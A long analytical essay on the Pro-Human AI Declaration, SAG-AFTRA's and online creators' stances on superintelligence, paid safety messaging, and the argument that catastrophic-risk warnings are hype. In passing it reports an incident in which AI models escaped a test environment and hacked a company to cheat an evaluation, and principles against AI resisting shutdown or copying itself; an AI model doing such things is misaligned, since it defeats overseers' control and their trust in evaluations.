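The declaration has 33 short principles under five headings, and several are stricter than anything in SB 1047. Its signers want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably." They would forbid designs that let an AI system copy itself, improve itself without human involvement, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. They would also require an independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control.

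The signers want developers and companies that deploy AI to be legally liable for defects, for misrepresenting what a system can do and for inadequate safety controls. Under their proposal, time limits on lawsuits would allow for harms that emerge slowly. Executives could face criminal penalties if they were responsible for catastrophic harm or for certain systems aimed at children.

Creative work gets much less attention. The preamble lists creators first when it describes a future with humans "replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions," but no principle deals with copyright, licensing or control over one's likeness. The principle on personal data might help an actor whose recorded voice counts as personal data, but it wouldn't help a novelist. The labeling rule would be useful to both. Nothing in the document would give an illustrator grounds to sue for payment for past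 training.

SAG-AFTRA therefore signed a text that offers much to safety advocates and rather little to actors. The same was true of its SB 1047 letter. This suggests that the union doesn't back only its own bills.

The Future of Life Institute convened the participants and ran the drafting process, according to NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech* (2026). The article disclosed that its reporter held a fellowship from a center that the institute has helped to fund. The drafting groups included the American Federation of Teachers, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Congress of Christian Leaders. They met in person several times and settled the text after a larger meeting in New Orleans from January 26 to 28. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026),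 listed SAG-AFTRA as a supporter. It is unclear whether anyone from the union helped write the principles, but they contain no clause on digital replicas, the union's main legislative cause, which suggests that it had little influence on them.

Few other creative bodies joined. The list of organizations includes the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association and some small businesses such as Illuminant Records and Reciprocity Music. It does not include the Authors Guild, the Writers Guild, the Directors Guild, NAVA, the Human Artistry Campaign or the Creators Coalition on AI. The big associations of rights holders, the RIAA, the MPA and the News/Media Alliance, are also missing. Some of these groups may not have been invited, so their absence does not prove that they objected. But the pattern resembles 2024, when performers supported SB 1047 and the companies that own their recordings and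 films did not.

### What a signature is worth

An endorsement is good evidence of commitment only if an uncommitted organization would have refused to give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five organizations like SAG-AFTRA would put serious effort into stopping superintelligence. Suppose 95% of those committed organizations would sign a declaration like this one, and 80% of the others would too, because they like the clauses on children or labeling and see no harm in the rest. A signature then raises the chance that the signer is committed from 20% to about 23%. If half of the committed organizations but only 5% of the others would spend a year lobbying for a ban, doing so would raise that chance from 20% to about 71%.

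The declaration was probably one of the less demanding commitments. Signing it cost no money and didn't oblige anyone to do anything afterward. A union also ran little risk of annoying its members, since 69% of the 1,004 likely voters in a poll published with the principles wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. In the version that participants ratified in New Orleans, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. A union lawyer could sign that and later oppose the superintelligence clause without breaking a promise. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, published a note with its endorsement saying that some of the liability provisions would need elaboration. SAG-AFTRA has no such note on the page, which could mean that it agreed with every clause or that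 it didn't study them.

The list of organizations also seems to have been lightly vetted. It includes a travel website, a company called Hoffmann-Beer Homes and an entry reading "Self," and several names appear twice.

At least a dozen people signed individually and gave SAG-AFTRA as their affiliation, including the union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, and five members of its local or national boards. Someone inside the union must have circulated the text, so its involvement went beyond one person filling in a form. Signing is still a much smaller commitment than spending money on the cause.

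The money for promoting the declaration's message came from AI safety advocates. In February the Future of Life Institute had launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human," with a budget of up to $8 million and advertisements in five states. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organizations. Its five areas of work include coordinating policy and creating demand for better AI products, but none is specifically about creative work.

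Safety advocates also supported labor. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor body that had endorsed the declaration, helped lead a letter that asked Congress to put workers at the center of federal AI legislation. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute added its name after the organizers had delivered the letter. Adding a late signature takes very little effort, but it suggests that the Future of Life Institute saw some obligation, or some advantage, in backing labor in return.

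SAG-AFTRA itself had other priorities that spring. It was negotiating a new contract with the studios, and its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told a labor summit on March 26 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Actors Union Pushes for Tax On AI Film Characters to Curb Use* (2026). He may be right about digital replicas, since a studio that signs a contract has to follow it. But a contract with film studios does not bind OpenAI's or Google's research laboratories, so this kind of bargaining can't achieve what the declaration's signers want on superintelligence. Within weeks of endorsing the declaration, the union also backed the White House's AI policy framework, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA ‘Strongly Supports’ Trump’s AI Policy Framework, Says Members ‘Deserve Protection’* reported.

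The union did side with safety advocates on one measure. It was among more than 250 organizations that asked Congress not to attach a ban on state AI laws to a defense spending bill. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* quotes the letter's warning about AI that helps people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons. The announcement is undated, so the letter may have come before the declaration. The letter also concerned preemption, an issue on which the two groups' interests already coincide.

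In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill closest to the declaration's superintelligence clause. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would also pause advanced AI development. It is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA or any other creative organization has taken a position on the bill. SAG-AFTRA's endorsement of the declaration in March does not show that it supports the bill, since a union could want superintelligence prohibited until scientists agree that it is safe and still think a general pause goes too far. Lobbying for the bill would be much better evidence of SAG-AFTRA's commitment than endorsing the declaration, because it would use up some of the union's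 influence with legislators who also decide the fate of the NO FAKES Act.

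## Artists and online creators as public voices on superintelligence

Unlike a union, actors and YouTubers who speak only for themselves don't have to save their influence for other bills. Since October 2025, many of them have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk itself, often with help or money from safety groups.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on October 22, 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration adopted both conditions, almost unchanged, in March 2026.

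In *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, Nolan (2025) described the statement's signers as a range of AI scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. They included the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, and the historian and writer Yuval Noah Harari. More than 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety covered the statement in its newsletter in late 2025. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition.

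The statement has no clause on copyright, likeness or pay, so the artists who signed it weren't seeking protections for their own trades. Their reasons for signing differed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quoted Fry's warning of "a power that we could neither understand nor control," which is the standard safety argument. Gordon-Levitt said he wanted AI tools that help cure diseases, but asked whether AI also had to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and earn fortunes from advertising. He said this is what big technology companies mean by superintelligence.

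Gordon-Levitt's complaint isn't about superintelligence as the statement's drafters meant it. A chatbot can groom a child without outperforming anyone at anything, and a law on child safety and advertising could address most of his complaint while laboratories kept working toward superintelligence. He may well fear loss of control too, since he and Mark Ruffalo quoted the 2023 statement on extinction after the SB 1047 veto. But the superintelligence statement is short enough that people can sign it because of quite different fears, and narrower measures than a prohibition would address some of them.

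### The AI Doc

Daniel Kwan, a founder of the Creators Coalition on AI, and Ted Tremper, who gave the coalition's first public update, were two of the five producers of the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. Focus Features scheduled the film for theaters on March 27, 2026, after its showing at the Sundance festival. Daniel Roher directed it with Charlie Tyrell and appears in it as a father-to-be who wants to understand the world his child will inherit.

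Safety advocates gave interviews for the film *The AI Doc* (2026). Apple TV's cast list includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Ladish features prominently in the trailer, which had 5.8 million views on YouTube. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also appear in the film. It is unclear whether any safety group helped fund it.

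Most critics liked the film, with 49 of 57 reviews favorable according to Apple TV's page. *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, on the website that Roger Ebert founded, said the best thing about the film was that it "seeks to raise awareness and spark conversation more than to draw conclusions." Others disliked it for much the same quality. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* called it an "unproductive both-sides documentary" that couldn't keep up with the technology. Garrett, in *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI*, summarized the film's remedy as an upgrade of society, with transparency and oversight. A frontier developer could endorse that remedy, which falls far short of a prohibition, without changing its plans.

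Screen Daily complained that the film lacked "any exploration of how AI could pose a challenge to filmmakers, performers and artists." The omission is strange because two members of the Creators Coalition helped produce the film, though they didn't direct it. The coalition's program omits tests for dangerous capabilities, so Kwan has worked on both subjects, but in separate projects. There is a decent case for keeping them separate, because audiences might take a Hollywood film about Hollywood jobs for special pleading. The performers who wrote to Newsom about SB 1047 likewise insisted that the bill wasn't about artists. But an illustrator who watches the film out of worry about work won't learn why the two problems might belong together.

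### Team Human

The largest group of online creators to take a position on superintelligence did so through Team Human, a 2026 campaign. Its statement begins, "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it," and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements." On the campaign's website, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the organizers endorse the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence and propose that governments track and guard the specialized chips that frontier developers need, much as they guard the ingredients for nuclear weapons. Under their plan, the United States, China and other major countries would slow down together, and an international watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did.

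Members of the public can add their names. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the fall, but it is unclear whether it has.

The creators who signed have more than 300 million subscribers in total, according to the organizers. Mark Rober, who makes engineering videos, has 83.1 million, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. The total overstates the audience because it counts people once for every channel they subscribe to. Subscribers also live all over the world, and some of these channels are popular with children, who can't vote. Even a tenth of the total would be far more people than any safety group reaches by itself.

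The campaign asks how many artists "have to compete with *copies of themselves*," listing this grievance alongside scams, deepfakes, undermined elections, AI-designed pandemics and human extinction. The plan has no remedy for it. A slowdown might delay better imitations, but it would leave today's voice and image generators in use. The line does acknowledge creators' main complaint, which the Statement on Superintelligence does not mention.

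Three signers give their reasons at the top of the list, and only one cites loss of control. The maker of Joseph's Machines, a channel with 7.73 million subscribers, points to a July 2026 incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on an evaluation. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and also worries about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. A labeling law could satisfy Hoyos, and cleaner power for data centers could address much of Nikole's concern. Three quotations are a tiny sample, and campaigners may have picked them for variety, but they suggest that the signers agree more on the slowdown than on the reasons for it.

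### Recruiting and paying video makers

For about a decade, donors worried about AI mostly paid for research and for persuading elites. More recently, safety groups have turned to mass audiences but have struggled to reach them on their own. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, while a single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. A ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science program, drew 1.8 million.

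Besides sponsoring episodes, funders have supported creators through fellowships and project funding. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. On Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, a creator who was already posting daily AI safety clips asked for about $2,000 a week to continue.

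Part of the purpose is to reach new audiences. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, a reporter's account of the influencer bootcamp in Berkeley, noted that few women usually visit the venue, a regular meeting place for people worried about AI. Seven of the fellows were women. One of them, Janet Oganah, who posts about AI and jobs, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that women make up about 70% of her audience, which includes many people from the African diaspora.

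The practice drew sharp criticism in September 2026, when the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about an offer she had refused. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who produces anxiety about AI, reports that a lobbying firm offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client and had already written the script, including the papers she should cite and the fear she should show on camera. If this account is accurate, and she had accepted, her viewers would have mistaken a client's opinion for her own.

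In *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"*, the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026) attributed the approach to philanthropists from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given sum. The blogger thought Hossenfelder was the wrong person to ask, because her followers want her independent judgment, but saw nothing wrong with making such offers to educators, since foundations and companies have long paid for children's television and viewers trust its makers to tell the truth.

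This defense is more convincing for lessons on the alphabet than for videos about human extinction. The blogger concedes that viewers of educational television needn't worry much about bias because the topics aren't new. But experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, so even a presenter who only wants to teach has to decide whose estimate to believe, and a sponsor has an interest in that decision. The defense does apply to videos that explain how researchers measure AI progress, and The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some of the sponsored videos do this.

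David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the broader accusation that donors had manufactured public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk to a small circle of philanthropists. The spending is real, but the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk last among their concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. Existential risk ought to rank higher if donors had created the distrust.

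The safety groups answer that they are informing people who would otherwise hear nothing. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, described a "massive awareness gap" and said that the public gets much of its information from creators. Green said he wanted to show his viewers a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews, including some with critics of the industry's hype. He himself leaned toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us," so ControlAI's money evidently didn't buy his beliefs. Viewers who trust Green might still want to know that ControlAI paid for a warning he doubts, which received 1.8 million views on his channel.

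AI companies' allies also pay for messages. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favored the industry, usually without telling their followers. The other side's hidden payments don't excuse hidden payments by safety groups, but the comparison suggests that disclosure matters more than payment. ControlAI discusses its sponsorships with reporters, while the firm that approached Hossenfelder wouldn't tell her who was paying.

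### Influence on opinion and on legislators

View counts measure only reach, and there seems to be little direct evidence on whether celebrities or video makers change what people think about AI. The closest evidence is a pilot study by Wilson, who gave people a three-minute article explaining superintelligence. Afterward, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain superintelligence to the public. But the article had no famous person attached to it, and a reaction measured right after reading may fade within a week.

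National polls can't settle the question either. When the Statement on Superintelligence came out, the Future of Life Institute's poll had already found that 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll released with the Pro-Human AI Declaration found slightly more support for a similar prohibition, and a September 2026 poll that Team Human cites found 68% in favor of a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The questions and samples differed, so the small rise may mean nothing. Most people seem to have agreed with the safety advocates before the video makers got involved, but to have ranked the issue last. Creators could therefore help most by making people care more, and a trusted host who returns to the subject every month seems more likely to do that than an actor's name on a petition.

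That trust is easy to damage. In August 2026, some of Green's viewers thought the phrase "I appreciate the pushback" in one of his videos sounded like a chatbot. Scientific American reported that he had written the line himself, but he publicly apologized for relying so heavily on AI to prepare his work. Viewers this attentive would probably also notice if he were reading a sponsor's script.

Video makers also lack the members and lobbyists that a union like SAG-AFTRA has. Rober can ask 83 million subscribers to write to their representatives, but he can't promise a senator their votes, and he has no staff to negotiate over a bill's wording. Safety groups can partly make up for this. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* records briefings for more than 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year and a coalition of over 110 British lawmakers who recognize superintelligence as a threat to national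 security. Team Human sensibly asks signers for a postal code so that it can send each signature to the right representative, though legislators may give the signatures less weight because signing takes only a minute.

One advantage of lacking a mandate is that nobody has the authority to bargain for Rober, Fry and Kurzgesagt together. A union's leaders can accept a likeness law on behalf of all their members and drop the subject of superintelligence, but a company would have to win over these creators one at a time. Google, a frontier developer that also owns the platform where the YouTubers earn their living, is best placed to try this with them. It could offer them payment for training data, or better tools for removing imitations of their voices, without slowing its AI research.

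## The view that catastrophic risk is industry hype

Team Human's organizers assume that warning people about loss of control will help restrain AI companies, but many writers who sympathize with creators think catastrophic risk is mostly hype that makes the companies look powerful. They believe an illustrator who repeats the warning gives OpenAI free publicity. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to stay out of an alliance with safety advocates, even one that promised better copyright laws.

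The view combines four claims: that talk of danger advertises the product's power, that it draws attention away from copied work and lost jobs, that it leads to rules that large firms can help write, and that AI systems aren't capable enough to be dangerous. A person can accept some of these and reject others.

### The case for the view

The journalist Brian Merchant made the advertising argument early, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023). He argued that OpenAI's chief executive kept telling the public how much his own product worried him because such "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited the company's marketing strategy. A frightening chatbot makes people curious to try it. More importantly, OpenAI needed contracts with large companies, and managers buy automation when they fear that competitors will get it first. Merchant took this point from the historian David Noble, who found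 that such fear drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s. Merchant added that a company truly afraid of its product wouldn't attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue mainly that talk of catastrophic risk is a distraction. They describe a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios" while a few companies grow rich on other people's creative work, data and labor. They contrast it with the case of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched her to a car thief.

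Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, argued that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" when they imagined superintelligent AI, according to Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017). He later told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that he doubted that the "alignment problem" of making AI systems pursue human goals was new. He said that large corporations already behave worse than most of their employees, and that nobody expects to fix that by solving a math problem.

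In the most recent academic version of this view, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the loudest alarm comes from the heads, chief scientists and investors of the frontier developers, and that protesters who treat "AI" as one dangerous agent amplify the companies' story. If this is right, joint campaigns with safety advocates waste creators' time and help the companies.

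Karla Ortiz, a concept artist and one of the first three plaintiffs to sue the makers of AI image generators, is a less certain example of this view. In her interview with the technology website Disconnect, she called the fight "existential", but she was talking about artists' livelihoods. Her account of how artists lose work is important to this debate, but she didn't mention catastrophic risk in the interview, let alone call it hype.

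### Danger as advertising

Warnings about catastrophic risk bring AI companies publicity. In 2026, news outlets reported that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development before humanity risked "losing control." The journalist Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, called this "a lot of free marketing" and pointed out that Anthropic's actual post was mostly about software that can build other software. The writer Cal Newport called such warnings "doom trolling" in his open letter *Dear AI Companies*.

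But some recent warnings are hard to explain as advertising. In September 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that his employer had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause development. A company that only wanted customers would discourage its staff from telling legislators this.

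Merchant is probably right that executives learned to profit from the fear of AI, but they didn't invent it, and it is older than their products. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) replied to Chiang, almost five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, that worries about AI risk did not originate in Silicon Valley.

Even where the advertising claim is true, it only explains why companies warn about catastrophic risk. People who sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglary, but burglary is still a real risk. A creator who distrusts Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has good reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, but Altman's motives can't show that the risk is imaginary.

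### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The distraction claim is easier to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Study 1 ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

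The experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

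The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were true, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted P under 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted P = 0.22) |
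| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted P = 0.67) |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted P = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted P = 0.71) |

The adjusted P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one result favors the distraction claim, the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in Study 2, but it just missed that threshold and disappeared in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read, and job losses were among their most pressing concerns.

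These experiments are good evidence that frightening headlines don't stop ordinary people from worrying about lost work. But they measured reactions to a handful of headlines rather than years of coverage, and they didn't include lawmakers, whom Bender and Hanna had in mind. Survey participants can raise both ratings at once, but a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days, and time spent on p(doom) leaves less for session musicians. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true," but they don't establish that for lawmakers.

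The evidence about lawmakers is thin and mixed. Schumer's question shows that extinction reached the Senate's agenda. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. In California in 2024, Governor Newsom signed the actors' likeness bills in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, so if either cause crowded out the other there, it was the immediate harms that crowded out the catastrophic ones.

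### Whether the warnings serve the companies' lobbying

*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) describes executives' alarm as both "perversely excellent marketing" and lobbying. Luccioni and LaCroix add that the same executives ask for cheap energy and looser environmental rules so they can build faster than China. Economists call the general pattern rent-seeking, or using politics to gain money at other people's expense. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) apply the term to leading AI firms, which they say lobby for favorable policies.

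Developers have mostly not supported safety bills, as they would be expected to if they had warned of catastrophe to get rules that suited them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A year later, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, a bill about that kind of risk, and Anthropic gave it only lukewarm approval. Only Anthropic's outright support for SB 53 in 2025 looks like a company asking for regulation. Both bills also applied only to the largest developers, so neither would have protected them from competition in the usual way, by burdening smaller rivals.

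This record weakens the claim about favorable rules, but it is consistent with the more cynical claim that executives may like warnings that impress investors and dislike laws that bind them. A creator could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's conduct that its warnings carry little commitment. But OpenAI's opposition also implies that a safety law would burden the company, which gives its critics a reason to want one.

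The critics have a stronger point about the content of the rules. Under SB 53 each developer writes its own safety framework, and SB 1047 would also have let developers choose their safeguards. A company that sets its own standards has considerable control over whether it meets them. Safety advocates share this concern, and the version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom required outside audits.

### What the systems can do

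*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* notes that chatbots were still telling people to put glue on pizza in 2024. People could reasonably doubt then that such software could threaten anyone. In January 2025, Chiang told Crockett that language models "don't become capable of actual reasoning" however much data and computing power they get, and that giving them reliable tools wouldn't make them reliable.

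Events in 2026 have undercut the claim that catastrophic risk is industry hype. That spring, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to *AI 163 Mythos Quest*, a weekly review of AI news. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and gave it to cybersecurity companies to repair the software, an effort called Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. VulnCheck meant this as criticism of the program, but the count also shows that an AI model found several thousand weaknesses faster than people could fix them.

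The claim that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous is therefore false for cyberattacks. Finding a flaw that professional programmers have missed for years takes reasoning in any practical sense. This doesn't show that these systems could design a pandemic or escape human control, but critics can no longer dismiss those risks by saying that the software only rephrases the internet.

Superintelligence is still disputed. Chiang once argued in the New Yorker that an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems design ever better versions of themselves, becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. AI has since begun to help build AI, as even Bode accepts, but nothing like a runaway explosion has happened. Chiang's latest argument, in Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang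 argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, is about consciousness. He may be right, but a program can get into a power grid without being conscious.

People who don't believe in superintelligence can still worry about the companies pursuing it. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, published in September 2026, Newport wrote that the laboratories' commitment to superintelligence had made them incapable of reform, and that he now favored intervention. He wants AI progress to continue under saner management, so he wouldn't sign a call for a general slowdown, but he might well support binding rules on those few companies.

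### Cheap output and lost work

The hype view is hard to reconcile with creators' main complaint, which is that AI threatens their jobs. If AI can replace a skilled illustrator within seconds, it is at least a powerful technology.

Ortiz replies convincingly that the software doesn't need to be good. She told Disconnect that people would win if quality were the test, but "the metric is the market itself." On film productions that hired her by the hour, she could show a director six or seven images while the image generator produced a hundred. The production cut her hours whether or not the director chose any of the generated images. Production houses have also asked veteran artists to paint over a machine-made image for half their usual fee. Merchant similarly predicted in 2023 that artists would find their work "not necessarily replaced but devalued" by cheaper services. In *Copywriters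 reveal how AI has decimated their industry*, Willison (2025) quotes a copywriter from Merchant's later interviews who had gone from being a valued professional to editing AI's text.

Employment figures support the idea that AI can displace workers just by being cheap. Hazra and colleagues cite research on online job markets that found 21% fewer posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and 17% fewer for image creation after image generators did. Those tools were far weaker than today's. A creator can therefore say, without contradiction, that AI is mediocre and that it is taking work.

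The answer only partly applies to catastrophic risk. A mediocre poster can still go on a billboard, but mediocre instructions for making a pathogen probably won't produce one. Quantity matters a lot in computer crime, because an attacker who sends a million clumsy emails needs only a few people to believe them, so Ortiz's argument about the hundred images applies there too. As the systems improve, creators who base their case on mediocre output will have to revise it, while those who fear capable systems will find that they share a premise with safety advocates.

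### Safety advocates' doubts about creators' causes

Some safety advocates return the complaint. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes a movement that gave up the name "AI safety" because other factions, "with concerns smaller than human extinction," had taken it over. Some in the movement denounce these factions as Luddites, while others favor alliances of convenience. The complaint isn't specifically about copyright, and few safety advocates seem to have attacked artists' claims by name. But the reasoning plainly covers those claims, because almost any dispute over royalties looks small to someone who puts the odds of extinction at 10%.

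The policy analyst Anton Leicht objects on more tactical grounds. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, he warns that environmental and labor groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks," so safety advocates will lose when the partners have to choose. Studios and record labels have large lobbies too. Some potential allies also distrust safety groups. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established ones of "coziness around AI development."

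Hazra and colleagues think safety researchers are wrong to treat work as a side issue. Governments and companies have to take account of ordinary people partly because they need their labor. If AI does most of the work, Hazra and colleagues argue, people could lose some of the control they exercise through voting, spending and taking part in society. If they are right, an illustrator's lost commissions are an early, small case of loss of human control. The argument deserves more attention than it gets from people who care only about rogue AI. But a shrinking market for book covers is still far from citizens being unable to influence their government, and royalties for past training wouldn't do much to prevent that.

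Safety advocates who aren't persuaded that catastrophic risk is hype still have a practical reason to talk about jobs. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that communication centered on extinction has failed to mobilize the public for long. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about employment, relationships and mental health. Creative workers who have lost work are a vivid example of the harm to employment, and they are unusually good at describing it.

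### Wordings that both sides accept

Company accountability is probably the easiest common ground. The Pro-Human AI Declaration calls for it, and Luccioni and LaCroix, who reject the catastrophe story, propose to enforce it. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Merchant describes AI executives as "uniquely powerful actors" who escape nearly all democratic constraint, and a safety advocate could say the same. But "accountability" leaves open what the companies must account for. For example, a court could make a developer pay every novelist whose book it copied without requiring any change to its tests for biological weapons.

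"Human control" is even less precise. Team Human uses it to mean that people, not machines, should decide humanity's future, while a screenwriter may take it to mean that people should write films. Chiang objects that it matters a great deal which humans are in control. He asked Crockett to imagine ExxonMobil owning an AI system that does exactly what it is told. Similarly, if a studio replaces its concept artists with an image generator that follows every instruction, the AI is under human control but the artists still lose their jobs.

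Politicians and artists who call AI an "existential" threat can mean different things. Transformer reported that when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on AI, he used the word for the possible end of humanity, while she used it for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Ortiz used it for the threat to her profession.

A concrete demand would sometimes serve artists and safety advocates better than a shared phrase. Ortiz wants "algorithmic disgorgement," in which a regulator orders a company to destroy models trained on improperly obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered this before. Applied to frontier developers, it would delete some of the systems that worry safety advocates most. But a developer could still train an equally dangerous model on licensed data, so the two groups would want disgorgement for different reasons,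 and their alliance might end once the developer had paid for its licenses.

### What creators say they fear

Most of the best-known defenders of the hype view are not artists. Merchant is a journalist, and Bender, Hanna, Luccioni and LaCroix are researchers. Chiang is a fiction writer, but his view alone doesn't show what artists in general think, and more than 180 artists backed SB 1047.

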